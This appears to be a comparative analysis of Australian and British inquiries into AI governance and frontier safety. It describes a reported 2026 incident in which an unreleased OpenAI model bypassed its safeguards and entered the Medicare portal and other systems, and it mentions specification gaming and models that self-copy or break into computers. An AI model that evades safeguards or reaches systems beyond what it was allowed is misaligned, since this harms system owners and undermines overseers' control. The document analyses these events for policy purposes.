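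The proposal for independent experts doesn't have that limit, at least as reported, but it would be hard to enforce. Leading AI companies are mostly foreign, so to place experts inside them Australia would need their consent, an agreement with their home governments, or leverage over their Australian business. Kwon's support for mandatory incident reporting was not an offer to accept outside experts. The third proposal, a review of government data protections, was the easiest to carry out because it needed nobody's permission. But it treats the AI agent like any other intruder and would not change how companies train or test their models.

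The final report was much broader. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported more than 40 recommendations. In Recommendation 44, the committee asked the government to work with unions and industry so that organisations and their workers gain from AI's effect on productivity, especially in small and medium-sized businesses. It also recommended programmes and awareness campaigns to show businesses how they might benefit from AI. The committee heard that workers often felt management had imposed AI on them, and it recommended earlier consultation. On copyright, it proposed a mechanism to help creators get paid, with penalties for companies that do not comply.

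The committee also wanted Australia to host more of the AI industry. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* describes its support for data centres and for training frontier models in Australia, with some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. The committee paired this with national standards for the data centres' effects on energy and water, and with conditions on companies that train advanced models in the country. Safety thus appeared partly as a condition of doing business in Australia, and in October those conditions had included early access for security agencies.

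The final report's other important proposal for frontier safety was an AI Safety Regulator, alongside a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. The government had already proposed a regulator on 10 November, two weeks before the report appeared, though the committee's October letter may have encouraged it to do so. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* linked the government's proposal to the Medicare incident. Dynamic Business notes that the committee acknowledged the prime minister's announcement.

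The regulator and the training conditions are the two measures in these accounts that bear most directly on frontier safety. Two out of 44 would be just under 5 per cent. The true share is at least that and probably higher, because reporters writing for business and telecommunications readers had little reason to list every safety measure. Even so, frontier safety was clearly more prominent in the October letter, written within weeks of the breach becoming public, than in the final report, which covered skills, consultation, copyright, infrastructure and small business, much as the mandate had.

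One would expect that pattern if the incident brought safety into the inquiry and the mandate shaped the rest of the work. But the scope would probably have widened somewhat anyway, because an early letter deals with urgent matters and a final report has to answer all the terms of reference.

### Disputes over the committee's independence

People had 25 days to send submissions, compared with about 45 in 2024. The petition on GetUp counted only 16 working days between the committee's creation and the closing date, and said this was too few to address 14 terms of reference in detail. It also objected that Labor and the Coalition dominated the committee, with Kate Chaney as the only independent member, and said it was "very likely" that the two parties had already decided the findings.

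A short deadline can affect who writes submissions and how good they are. Organisations with policy staff can adapt an existing paper in three weeks, but a researcher with new technical evidence may not finish in time. The committee then had until 30 November to report, so the inquiry took a little over three months, compared with eight months for its predecessor.

The claim that the parties had settled the findings in advance is hard to reconcile with the October letter. Neither party could have planned in August to cite a breach that the government had not yet heard about. The claim is more plausible for copyright or data centres, where both parties had time to form a position before the inquiry began.

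After the letter's release, David Pocock, the independent senator who had called for an AI safety centre in 2024, said that the prime minister's office had checked and marked a copy before the committee sent it. The Queenslander reported that the news agency AAP had seen the marked-up copy, in which a senior adviser had made multiple suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. Pocock said he was increasingly concerned that the committee's work was serving "a political purpose" instead of genuine scrutiny.

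The committee's chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, and her opposition counterpart, Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, insisted that it was still working independently. Briskey praised the cooperation between government, opposition and crossbench, and described the inquiry as "getting above politics". She acknowledged that some members disagreed with the overall approach but said they had reached consensus on the letter.

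The markings are good evidence that the prime minister's office reviewed advice addressed to the prime minister. They are weaker evidence that the office changed the advice, because the report of the markings doesn't identify which passages the adviser wanted to alter or whether the committee altered them. Cooperation between the parties does not resolve Pocock's complaint, since a Coalition senator can agree to a text without knowing what the prime minister's staff wrote on it. If the office did influence the letter, the safety proposals may partly reflect what the government was already willing to do, which would make the committee weaker evidence of what parliamentarians conclude on their own.

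The questioning of company witnesses also drew complaints. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* on 7 October that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions himself.

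Duniam had a point, because committees rely on experts to tell them what to ask. But preparing for a witness is the committee's job, so Walsh had some grounds for complaint. Near the end of Kwon's evidence, Andrew Hastie, a Coalition member of parliament, invited him to give a 60-second "elevator pitch" on AI's benefits for Australian parents and workers. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. The question suited an inquiry into competitiveness and living standards, but it gave OpenAI a chance to advertise at a hearing where it had come to apologise. But the same session also produced Kwon's support for mandatory reporting and details of OpenAI's new monitoring.

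Darcie Newland, a policy officer at the Working with Women Alliance, also thought the committee had given AI companies "free rein to advertise", but she wanted it to ask about harms already happening. In The Point's *AI Select Committee*, she argued that the debate on AI safety neglects these harms because it gives so much attention to systems that might escape human control. Her examples included fake sexual images of real women, synthetic child abuse material, and discrimination in employment, housing and health care. She wrote that the committee had not asked about these harms.

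Newland's criticism suggests that more attention to frontier risk does not necessarily make an inquiry better. A breach by an AI agent gives a committee a specific company and date to ask about, which discrimination spread across thousands of decisions does not. An incident can therefore push other subjects out of a hearing, just as a narrow mandate can. However, the committee could have discussed Medicare in October and still asked about the harms Newland described, since it also had time for an elevator pitch.

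## Australia's rapid review of an AI-driven cyber incident, 2026

While the joint committee took evidence in public, federal officials ran a separate inquiry into the Medicare breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the terms of reference on 24 September 2026, and the government released 18 recommendations on 10 November. The terms treat as fact that an AI model had misbehaved on its own, which neither parliamentary mandate had done. They direct the review to cover reporting, coordination, law and network security, but not why the model misbehaved.

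### The breach

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal run by the agency Services Australia, and reached public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model had not obtained personal details, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, said the information was aggregated and later became public. The model also got into three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI knew of the breach in August but did not tell the government until September.

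The direct harm was small. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the model bypassed safeguards during training. The breach therefore arose from a developer's internal work, which the Senate's 2024 terms of reference on the uptake of AI barely covered.

### What "mis-aligned activity" concedes

The background paragraph of *Terms of Reference* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2026) describes a non-public OpenAI model "undertaking mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something its developers or users did not intend. In 2024 the Senate committee had listed evading human control as something frontier models might do, and *Terms of Reference* describes a related failure as having occurred.

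The department took this description from OpenAI's own report of the incident, and the terms don't provide for anyone to test it. That matters because the word "mis-aligned" attributes the fault to the model. One could also describe the event as a company giving an unreleased model access to the live internet and failing to notice for weeks what it did there. Both descriptions may be true, but the second leads more quickly to questions about the company's staff and procedures.

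The wording also stops short of loss of control, since it doesn't describe anyone trying and failing to stop the model.

### Five areas, none of them about the model

The mandate has an incident framing, since its opening words concern a particular cyber incident affecting government systems. Its stated objective looks further ahead, to whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing are fit to prepare for and respond to "a cyber incident involving AI". The department asked for recommendations in five areas:

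- **Reporting:** obligations, thresholds and systems for reporting AI-driven cyber incidents, vulnerabilities that AI identifies, and "cyber-related AI safety incidents".
- **Government coordination:** which agencies do what during an AI incident, how they share information and when they escalate.
- **Duties of AI firms:** whom they must notify and how they must cooperate.
- **Adequacy of law:** whether existing systems, offences, penalties and enforcement deter AI-driven cyber incidents.
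- **Network security:** how to strengthen government systems against AI vulnerabilities.

Officials could work through all five areas without learning what OpenAI had told the model to do, which safeguards it bypassed or why the company's monitoring missed it. No area covers whether developers should limit what a model can reach during training, or how they use unreleased models internally, and the terms have no catch-all clause. These questions would most likely fit under the adequacy of law, because a limit on training could prevent incidents. But the examples under that heading are offences, liabilities and penalties, which mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

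The government had the expertise to ask about causes. On 11 August, six weeks before the review's terms appeared, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice on why AI agents take unexpected actions. An agent may exploit a loophole to meet its objective in a way the user did not want, which is known as specification gaming. Ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries also raise the risk. Telling the government about the breach sooner would not address these causes, which call for different remedies. If OpenAI's model misread a vague instruction, a clearer one might have prevented the breach. If training had rewarded the model for getting past obstacles, OpenAI might need to change the training.

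*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, makes the same case more generally. It argues that thorough investigations are essential to understanding why AI systems misbehave, and that existing reporting regimes don't reliably produce them. Its main example is another 2026 breach, in which OpenAI agents got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation.

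The narrower mandate is defensible. The department had been asked to examine the government's preparedness, and officials with less than seven weeks were poorly placed to investigate a training run at an American company. They could do more about their own escalation procedures. But a review of preparedness depends on knowing what to prepare for, and the terms are based on the assumption that this is a cyber incident.

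Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* objected to that assumption in April, two months before the breach. It argues that when a model evades its operators and copies itself, the harm comes from autonomous behaviour rather than a compromised system, so a cyber framework brings in the wrong people with the wrong plan. The objection applies only partly here, because the Medicare portal was compromised and cyber specialists were the right people to secure it. They were less obviously the right people to explain the model, but the review also included AI specialists.

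### A review inside government

The department led the review and worked with Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Australian Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Bot Mutiny, citing the prime minister's media release, also lists the Office of AI. The terms of reference do not provide for public submissions, hearings or a panel of outside experts, and do not list OpenAI as a participant. The public also had no chance to influence the mandate, because the department published it on the day that Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) reported the breach.

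This made the review quick and gave the AI Safety Institute a role in it. It also meant that Services Australia, which ran the breached portal, helped examine the government's preparedness and response. The response needed some scrutiny, since emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed delays and worries in Canberra. An agency involved in an incident has to supply the facts, but it can do that without helping to write the conclusions.

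The government had received advice about AI incident reporting before the Medicare breach. On 30 April, the charity Good Ancestors made a submission to a consultation on ministers' powers over critical infrastructure. The submission, *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), linked those powers to AI incident reporting. Good Ancestors had also given evidence to the 2024 Senate inquiry. The submission does not show that the review's officials read it.

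### How the recommendations fit the mandate

News coverage of the 18 recommendations focused on what they would mean for AI companies. Bot Mutiny identifies three by number and gives much of their wording, and EconoTimes describes three other proposals more briefly.

| Proposal | Area of the mandate | Does it go beyond the mandate? |
|---|---|---|
| Consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting (recommendation 3) | Reporting | Yes, it includes misaligned behaviour with no cyber element |
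| Explore ways to support reporting of incidents and near misses, such as protections for those who disclose them (recommendation 4) | Reporting; duties of AI firms | Partly, because it covers AI safety incidents generally |
| Consider criminal penalties for serious non-compliance and a "failure to prevent" offence (recommendation 8) | Adequacy of law | Yes, the offence would cover harmful conduct of any kind |
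| More transparency | Probably duties of AI firms | Unclear |
| Deeper involvement in international AI initiatives | None of the five | Yes, though the background mentions common international reporting standards |
| More research and development to support safer adoption | None of the five | Yes |

Recommendation 3 makes a change that is small in wording but important. The mandate covered "cyber-related AI safety incidents", whereas the recommendation covers AI safety reporting "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". If a developer found that a model had been deceiving its testers without accessing anyone else's computer, the recommended reporting could cover it, but the mandate would not clearly have done so. The officials' terms described misalignment only as background, but they included it in a proposed legal duty.

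Recommendation 4 addresses a problem that a reporting duty creates. A company that reports a near miss gives regulators evidence against itself, so it has a reason to decide that nothing reportable happened. The review suggested protections like Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information that companies share about cyber incidents. But strong protection could also shelter a careless developer, and recommendation 8 is in tension with such protection because it threatens companies with prosecution. Parliament would have to decide which disclosures to protect and which can be used in court.

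Under recommendation 8, a company could commit the "failure to prevent" offence if a model it developed behaved harmfully and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop this. Of the known recommendations, this one comes closest to addressing the question missing from the mandate. A court might have to examine how the company trained, tested and contained the model to decide whether it took reasonable steps. But the court would do so case by case and after the harm, and the offence would not itself set limits on training.

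Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun is imperfect because an owner can check whether a gun is loaded, while a developer may test a model carefully and still miss a dangerous tendency. The effect of the offence would therefore depend mostly on how much testing counts as reasonable. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the proposed laws would have covered the breach.

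The research proposal is odd in a different way because it raises adoption in a review whose five areas don't mention it. In 2024, safety groups similarly raised frontier risk in an inquiry about adoption.

None of these six proposals deals mainly with government coordination or network security, which probably account for several of the other recommendations. Network security was also the area where the government had least need to wait for recommendations. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Department of Home Affairs told agencies in May, a month before the breach, to fix long-neglected security fundamentals because frontier AI was cutting the time needed for an attack from days to hours. CNA reported in late September, more than a month before the government released the recommendations, that it had ordered departments to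 review outdated computer systems urgently.

The government has not published the review's findings or its full report. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Marles said the report made clear that Australia already had "really good cybersecurity protections". Without the findings, nobody outside government can check his account or see whether officials discussed the model's behaviour in more depth, so the report stage can't be scored. In both the mandate and the recommendations, frontier risk counts as examined and loss of control as mentioned.

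### The planned safety regulator

Albanese announced an AI safety regulator on the same day that he released the recommendations. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) says that it would enforce safety and security standards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, with significant penalties for those that fail to comply. The government proposed six duties for these companies:

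- maintain security controls through every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

Information Age reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. This would give its tests a legal consequence they previously lacked.

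Much of this started before the review. In its response to the 2024 Senate inquiry, the Australian Government had said that existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. But it had announced mandatory national standards by late August 2026, before OpenAI told it that an OpenAI model had entered the Medicare portal in June. The review's terms describe the development of those standards as already under way. Ministers were also worried about misaligned models by then. In July, Shepparton News reported that Andrew Charlton, while setting out the government's plans, said AI systems were already cheating and "going their own way". He wanted to deal with this while it was "still confined to the testing lab".

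The case for a regulator also predates the breach. In June, The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* pointed out that Australia had separate regulators for AI in medical devices and in aviation, but nobody responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. It reported that 78 to 93 per cent of experts, depending on the risk, rated the government's measures inadequate.

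The breach probably explains the package's timing and its emphasis on security. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the whole package as the government's response to the breach. The review's separate influence is harder to identify. Rapid notification matches the review's mandate and its recommendation 3, but OpenAI had already told the joint committee that it would support mandatory reporting. Independent evaluation resembles the committee's October proposal to put experts inside AI companies. EconoTimes attributes the regulator's role in monitoring security controls to "the government's recommendations", which suggests some overlap with the review. Xinhua, however, treats the regulator and the review's recommendations as two announcements. The possible criminal offence is the part most clearly traceable to the review.

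The duty to maintain security controls during development goes further than the review's mandate because it would apply to a model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. It would cover companies that operate in Australia, wherever they train their models. This would give Australia more leverage than the joint committee's proposed condition on companies that train models in the country, since a developer can move its training more easily than it can give up its Australian customers. A developer with no Australian business could still avoid the duty.

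EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government also intended the duties to build trust and attract investment. This gives the government a reason to keep the duties if companies and the public value a credible regulator, but to soften them if a large investor objects.

Accepting the 18 recommendations did not change the law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations ask officials to consider incident reporting but do not create a duty to report. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, after more consultation, and as of 20 November it had not decided how large the penalties would be. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted the government to set capability requirements for the people who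 test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

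## Two British parliamentary inquiries into AI governance and language models, 2022–2024

In October 2022 a House of Commons committee opened an inquiry into AI governance, citing concerns about bias and unexplained decisions. Ten months later it listed a possible threat to human life among twelve challenges for policymakers. In July 2023 a House of Lords committee began a separate inquiry into large language models. It asked witnesses about human extinction and concluded that the government had become too preoccupied with high-stakes AI safety. ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit changed the debate during this period. Other British committees took up AI in 2025 and 2026.

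### The Commons committee's first questions

The Science and Technology Committee launched its inquiry on 20 October 2022. The law firm Burges Salmon reported that the inquiry's first question was "How effective is current governance of AI in the UK?" The committee then asked about the strengths and weaknesses of current arrangements, including for research. Burges Salmon's *MPs to examine regulating AI in new inquiry* adds that the committee also asked whether the government's proposed approach was the right one. On the inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the committee named biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decision-making as concerns. None of these questions or concerns was about existential risk.

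The mandate has a harm-list framing because its opening is neutral and its named concerns are particular harms. It includes neither frontier risk nor loss of control. Submissions closed on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The committee's chair, Greg Clark, began the first hearing by saying that he had asked ChatGPT for three questions such an inquiry might pursue. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the suggested questions covered ethics and transparency, the effects on jobs and the economy, and how to balance innovation against potential harms. Clark saw an "uncanny resemblance" to the committee's own questions, and his clerks thought it highly likely that ChatGPT had had access to the committee's questions. It is at least as likely that these were the questions people usually asked about AI at the time.

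### Existential risk at the first hearing

The witnesses at that hearing on 25 January 2023 included Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher there. Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked Osborne whether people should be frightened of AI. Osborne was willing to predict only rapid change. When Stringer asked about international rules, Osborne listed bias, threats to privacy, military uses, social media and disruption to jobs.

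Dawn Butler, another Labour member, then asked Osborne to explain the different types of bias in machine learning. He said that unbiased data would not solve the whole problem, because an AI system pursues the goal people give it even when they meant something else. He gave the example of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a piece of steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then started pushing children in. Many arguments about loss of control start from this problem. Butler said this problem was why she was "very worried and nervous" about AI.

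Later in the session, Osborne said he believed that predictions of an existential threat could come true, and suggested reducing the danger with international controls like those on nuclear weapons. Cohen asked the committee to imagine a button on Mars that was supposed to bring geopolitical dominance but would kill everyone when pressed. He argued that countries would not race to reach the button if they all understood what it did. Osborne thought companies were already in a race. Computer Weekly reported that he told members technology firms were willing to drop safeguards to keep up with competitors.

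The committee heard about extinction in January 2023, two months before the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in developing the most powerful models and made many governments take notice. Its choice of witnesses, rather than the date, explains why the subject came up. Written evidence may have influenced that choice, since Cohen had sent in a submission.

### The twelfth of twelve challenges

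The House of Commons committee, by then renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023. The report lists twelve challenges, including bias, privacy, copyright, liability and employment. The last is the "existential challenge". The committee wrote that some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and that "if that is a possibility, governance needs to provide protections for national security".

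The sources for this passage help to explain how the challenge got onto the list. Three came from evidence to the inquiry by Osborne, by Cohen, and jointly by Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think-tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher. The joint submission described how AI could help create biological or chemical weapons, cause unintended military escalation or undermine nuclear deterrence. The passage's other sources all date from late March to late June 2023. The committee quoted Ian Hogarth, the investor the government had just chosen to lead its AI taskforce, who had written a newspaper article about "God-like AI" that might be beyond human control. It also quoted Matt Clifford, a government adviser, who thought models might be able to kill many people within two years.

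The witnesses had raised the subject in January, but most of the material came from the public debate that spring, which was probably also why the committee gave the subject a heading. The committee was still working from its questions of October 2022, so the mandate can't explain the addition.

The committee did not say whether it thought the danger was real. It contrasted Osborne and Cohen with sceptics such as Joelle Pineau, an AI research executive at Meta, who complained that the focus on human-like AI left no room for other discussions. It also quoted the government's view that existential risks were "high impact but low probability". But in an earlier chapter it advised against seeing AI "as something that creates sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". The committee thereby rejected part of the case for existential risk without giving reasons. National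 security is also an odd remedy, since it mostly means protecting a country from its enemies, and an AI system that nobody controls would threaten every country. In the interim report, frontier risk counts as examined and loss of control counts as mentioned.

The committee recommended that the government address all twelve challenges and make them the basis for discussion at the coming summit, which would have made existential risk one topic among many.

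Clifford, who had been the prime minister's representative at the summit, gave evidence a week after it. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of AI*, on 28 May 2024, shortly before a general election. The committee wrote that debates about regulation had often centred on its twelve challenges. The existential challenge was thus still part of its framework, but the proposals described in Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* are about how regulation operates. The committee wanted the next government to report to Parliament every quarter on how well its approach was working and whether its own criteria for legislating had been met. These reports would cover extinction only if ministers had included it in those criteria or chose to raise it.

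### The Lords committee's three-year horizon

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee covers the media, digital and creative industries, so extinction was not an obvious subject for it. In its call for evidence, reprinted in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), it said it would examine what needed to happen "over the next 1–3 years" for the UK to respond to the models' opportunities and risks. The first two of its six main questions repeated the limit:

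- "How will large language models develop over the next three years?"
- "What are the greatest opportunities and risks over the next three years?"

The other four questions covered the government's white paper on AI, the regulators' expertise, the options for managing risks and opportunities, and the approaches of other countries. None named existential risk. But in its introduction to the questions, the committee noted that it was hard to know what a model might "do without supervision", and that some might find "perverse ways of achieving aims". The mandate therefore counts as mentioning loss of control, unlike the Australian Senate's terms the following year. The mandate is hard to classify because it balances opportunities and risks. A harm-list framing fits best, since the introduction names disinformation, fraud, hacking, biased training data and other harms.

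The chair, Baroness Stowell, stressed the time limit at the first hearing, on 12 September 2023, saying that the inquiry would look at "the here and now" rather than necessarily at the future (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The committee still questioned witnesses about the most extreme risks.

| Witness | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at Cohere, which sells language models | Whether the models pose limited or existential risk | Limited risk; he saw no strong existential risk |
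| Stuart Russell, computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley | The same | They are not on the direct path to superintelligence, but are "a piece of the puzzle" |
| Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce | Whether the taskforce was for reducing risks or creating opportunities | Both, but national security risks came first |
| Angela McLean, Government Chief Scientific Adviser | Warning signs of catastrophic risk | Nobody had agreed on any |
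| Viscount Camrose, minister for AI | The government's balance between safety and innovation | He hoped to give them equal emphasis in future |

Stowell began the session on risk by asking about existential risk. According to the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 19 September, Russell replied that current models could not make and carry out long-term plans, which they would probably need to do to overcome human resistance. He added that many research groups were making rapid progress on this. Some of his colleagues thought there might be "as little as five years" to decide what to do. He was more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20.

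After two questions on the subject, Baroness Harding brought the session back to risks that were already emerging or could emerge within one to three years. Loss of control still came up in the answers. When she asked Russell about immediate risks, he said that developers probably could not guarantee that a model would not copy itself. When Baroness Featherstone later asked what the government should do, he proposed recalling any system that copied itself or broke into another computer.

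### Catastrophic and existential risk in the Lords report

The committee heard 41 witnesses and published its report on 2 February 2024. It took its definition of a catastrophe from the government's National Risk Register, which sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It considered three ways a model might cause one: helping someone release a biological or chemical agent, powering destructive cyberattacks, or failing suddenly while connected to critical infrastructure such as the electricity network.

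The committee concluded that such catastrophes were not likely within three years but that it couldn't rule them out. It was more troubled by McLean's evidence that there were no agreed warning signs, which it called an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute, the government body that had grown out of Hogarth's taskforce, to publish "as an immediate priority" an assessment of how catastrophes could happen and what would signal them. It also recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, because it thought relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms was naïve.

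The committee discussed existential risk separately and was more dismissive of it. It described a scenario in which people gradually hand over control to systems they don't understand, or in which a system pursues goals at odds with human welfare. It considered existential risks "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within a decade, and hoped that concern about them would decline. In the executive summary it went further and called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", although it accepted in the main text that the long-term likelihood was still in dispute.

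The hearings and the report examined both existential risk and loss of control, despite the inquiry's three-year horizon. But the horizon affected the committee's conclusions, because a danger that was unlikely before 2027 became a low priority almost by definition, even if preparing for it would take longer than three years. The committee avoided this mistake with catastrophic risk, wanting work on warning signs to start immediately even though it did not expect a catastrophe soon. It could have applied the same reasoning to existential risk, but said only that the government had a duty to monitor all eventualities.

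The ten-year estimate has a different weakness. The committee had asked for evidence about the next three years, so it had less evidence for a ten-year forecast. It cited surveys that gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035, other respondents who thought this unlikely, and Russell's remark about 20 years. The committee had also heard from Russell about colleagues who expected to have as little as five years, but it left this out of its report. Those colleagues may have been wrong, but their view was directly relevant to a ten-year forecast.

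No known AI disaster has met the committee's definition of a catastrophe. However, the committee had said that no system could yet navigate the internet semi-autonomously and break into another computer, and in June 2026, less than three years after the report, an OpenAI agent did roughly that when it entered Australia's Medicare portal.

### Was the government's view of safety too narrow?

The committee's best-known argument was about the government's shift in focus from AI adoption to risk. In April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce that would build up British AI and encourage the adoption of safe models. By September they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its main job was to evaluate risk. In the same months they disbanded the AI Council, whose role included promoting adoption, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Wendy Hall,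 a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had pivoted into a "tunnel of safety and security risks".

The committee considered safety important and argued that a country needs a strong AI industry to be good at it. Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, said that people often learn the skills most needed in AI safety by working on commercial models. If the UK built few such models, experts would leave, other countries would have more say over international standards, and the UK would depend on a few foreign companies for a critical technology. The committee also feared that a narrow focus would distract from harms already under way, such as discrimination and synthetic child abuse material. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, added that big technology companies had largely shaped the view of risk on the summit's agenda.

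Hogarth had already given much of the best reply at the first hearing, when Harding asked whether his taskforce was focused on reducing risks rather than creating opportunities. He said no, calling it "a sequencing challenge". The government had to deal first with the risks that could do large-scale harm if it acted late, and it was starting from very little. When he arrived, the department had one researcher with a background in machine learning, so the companies were "marking their own homework" on safety. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to develop and sell AI without government help. They have much weaker reasons to pay for safety, as the government had acknowledged in a paper for the summit. On that view, public money and attention make the most difference when they go to safety. Russell made a similar case for safety, saying "it is benefits only if safety".

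The committee's own findings support this reply. It is hard to argue that the government was focusing too much on severe risks when nobody could say what the warning signs of a catastrophe would be. The government had also kept other priorities. By the committee's figures, the AI Safety Institute would get about £400 million by the end of the decade, while ministers had announced £1.4 billion for computing facilities in 2023 alone. The change the committee described was clearer in speeches, advisory boards and the taskforce's remit than in spending.

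The committee's case was stronger on who should advise the government. Security experts and AI researchers may miss how a system treats benefit claimants or job applicants, so the committee's recommendation to add ethicists and social scientists to the institute's advisers was sensible. It would broaden safety work without reducing it. Overall, the recommendations gave the institute more to do, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's complaint that the government was paying too much attention to high-stakes safety.

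Some who praised the report were more worried than the committee. In the Lords debate of November 2024, published in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, Lord Strasburger congratulated the committee on its work but said he was "deeply worried" about the "breakneck pace" of development and the lack of any meaningful attempt to regulate it, except possibly by the European Union.

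## The British business committee's change from workforce to safety, 2026

In March 2026 a House of Commons committee opened an inquiry into what AI meant for businesses and workers. In October the same committee, under a new name, opened another into AI adoption, safety and governance, and about five weeks later it published a report on ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Ten of the committee's eleven members stayed the same, whereas the earlier British inquiries differed from each other in members and remit as well as wording. This makes the pair the closest available test of the effect of changing a mandate. The new mandate only partly explains the shift to safety, because the committee was planning to ask companies about failures of human control over AI before the mandate changed.

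### A new department and a new name

The Business and Trade Committee followed the work of the Department for Business and Trade. AI policy belonged mostly to a separate technology department, which had its own Commons committee. After a change of prime minister in the summer, the government created a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The committee took the same name, and its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes its job as examining the new department's spending, administration and policy.

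This gave the business committee a stronger claim to examine AI safety, though not the only one. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now worked from the Cabinet Office as well, and the science committee kept asking him about safety. The business committee had already questioned Narayan in July under its old remit, when he was still a minister in the technology department.

The 11 members at a June hearing were those listed in the November report, except that Nesil Caliskan had replaced Justin Madders. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, remained chair.

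### The workforce mandate

The Business and Trade Committee opened the first inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, on 10 March. According to its web page, the inquiry aims to understand the "opportunities and costs for businesses and the workforce" and recommend priorities to government. The background text covers uneven uptake, productivity, and jobs that AI would destroy or create. According to a summary by the British Business Excellence Awards, the committee's questions included what benefits AI was already bringing to businesses, the health service and local government, what was blocking further gains, and whether some sectors relied too heavily on a few large technology platforms.

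This is an adoption framing that does not include frontier risk or loss of control. Most people would take "costs", next to "the workforce", to mean lost jobs, although the word could also cover the cost of an AI-assisted cyberattack to a business. People had until 3 April, a little over three weeks, to submit evidence.

| Hearing | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Two computer scientists | Microsoft, a data centre company and the trade body techUK | Investors and a network of software founders |
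| 16 June | NatWest, Siemens, Accenture and the manufacturers' body Make UK | Start-ups, small firms, an accountant and the agency Innovate UK | A council, the union UNISON and the NHS |
| 8 July | Researchers on work, the Trades Union Congress and the chair of a London taskforce on AI and jobs | Education, skills and pensions bodies | Three ministers |

The committee heard 30 witnesses at these hearings. None came from an AI safety organisation, or from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

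### Frontier risk in the workforce hearings

Frontier AI came up in the first minute of the first hearing, but it was presented as an economic contest. According to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Sarah Edwards, who was chairing, described a global race to build and control the most advanced systems and asked where Britain stood in it. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thought the idea of a race was dangerous for Britain because it would lead the country to chase innovations that did nothing for its citizens.

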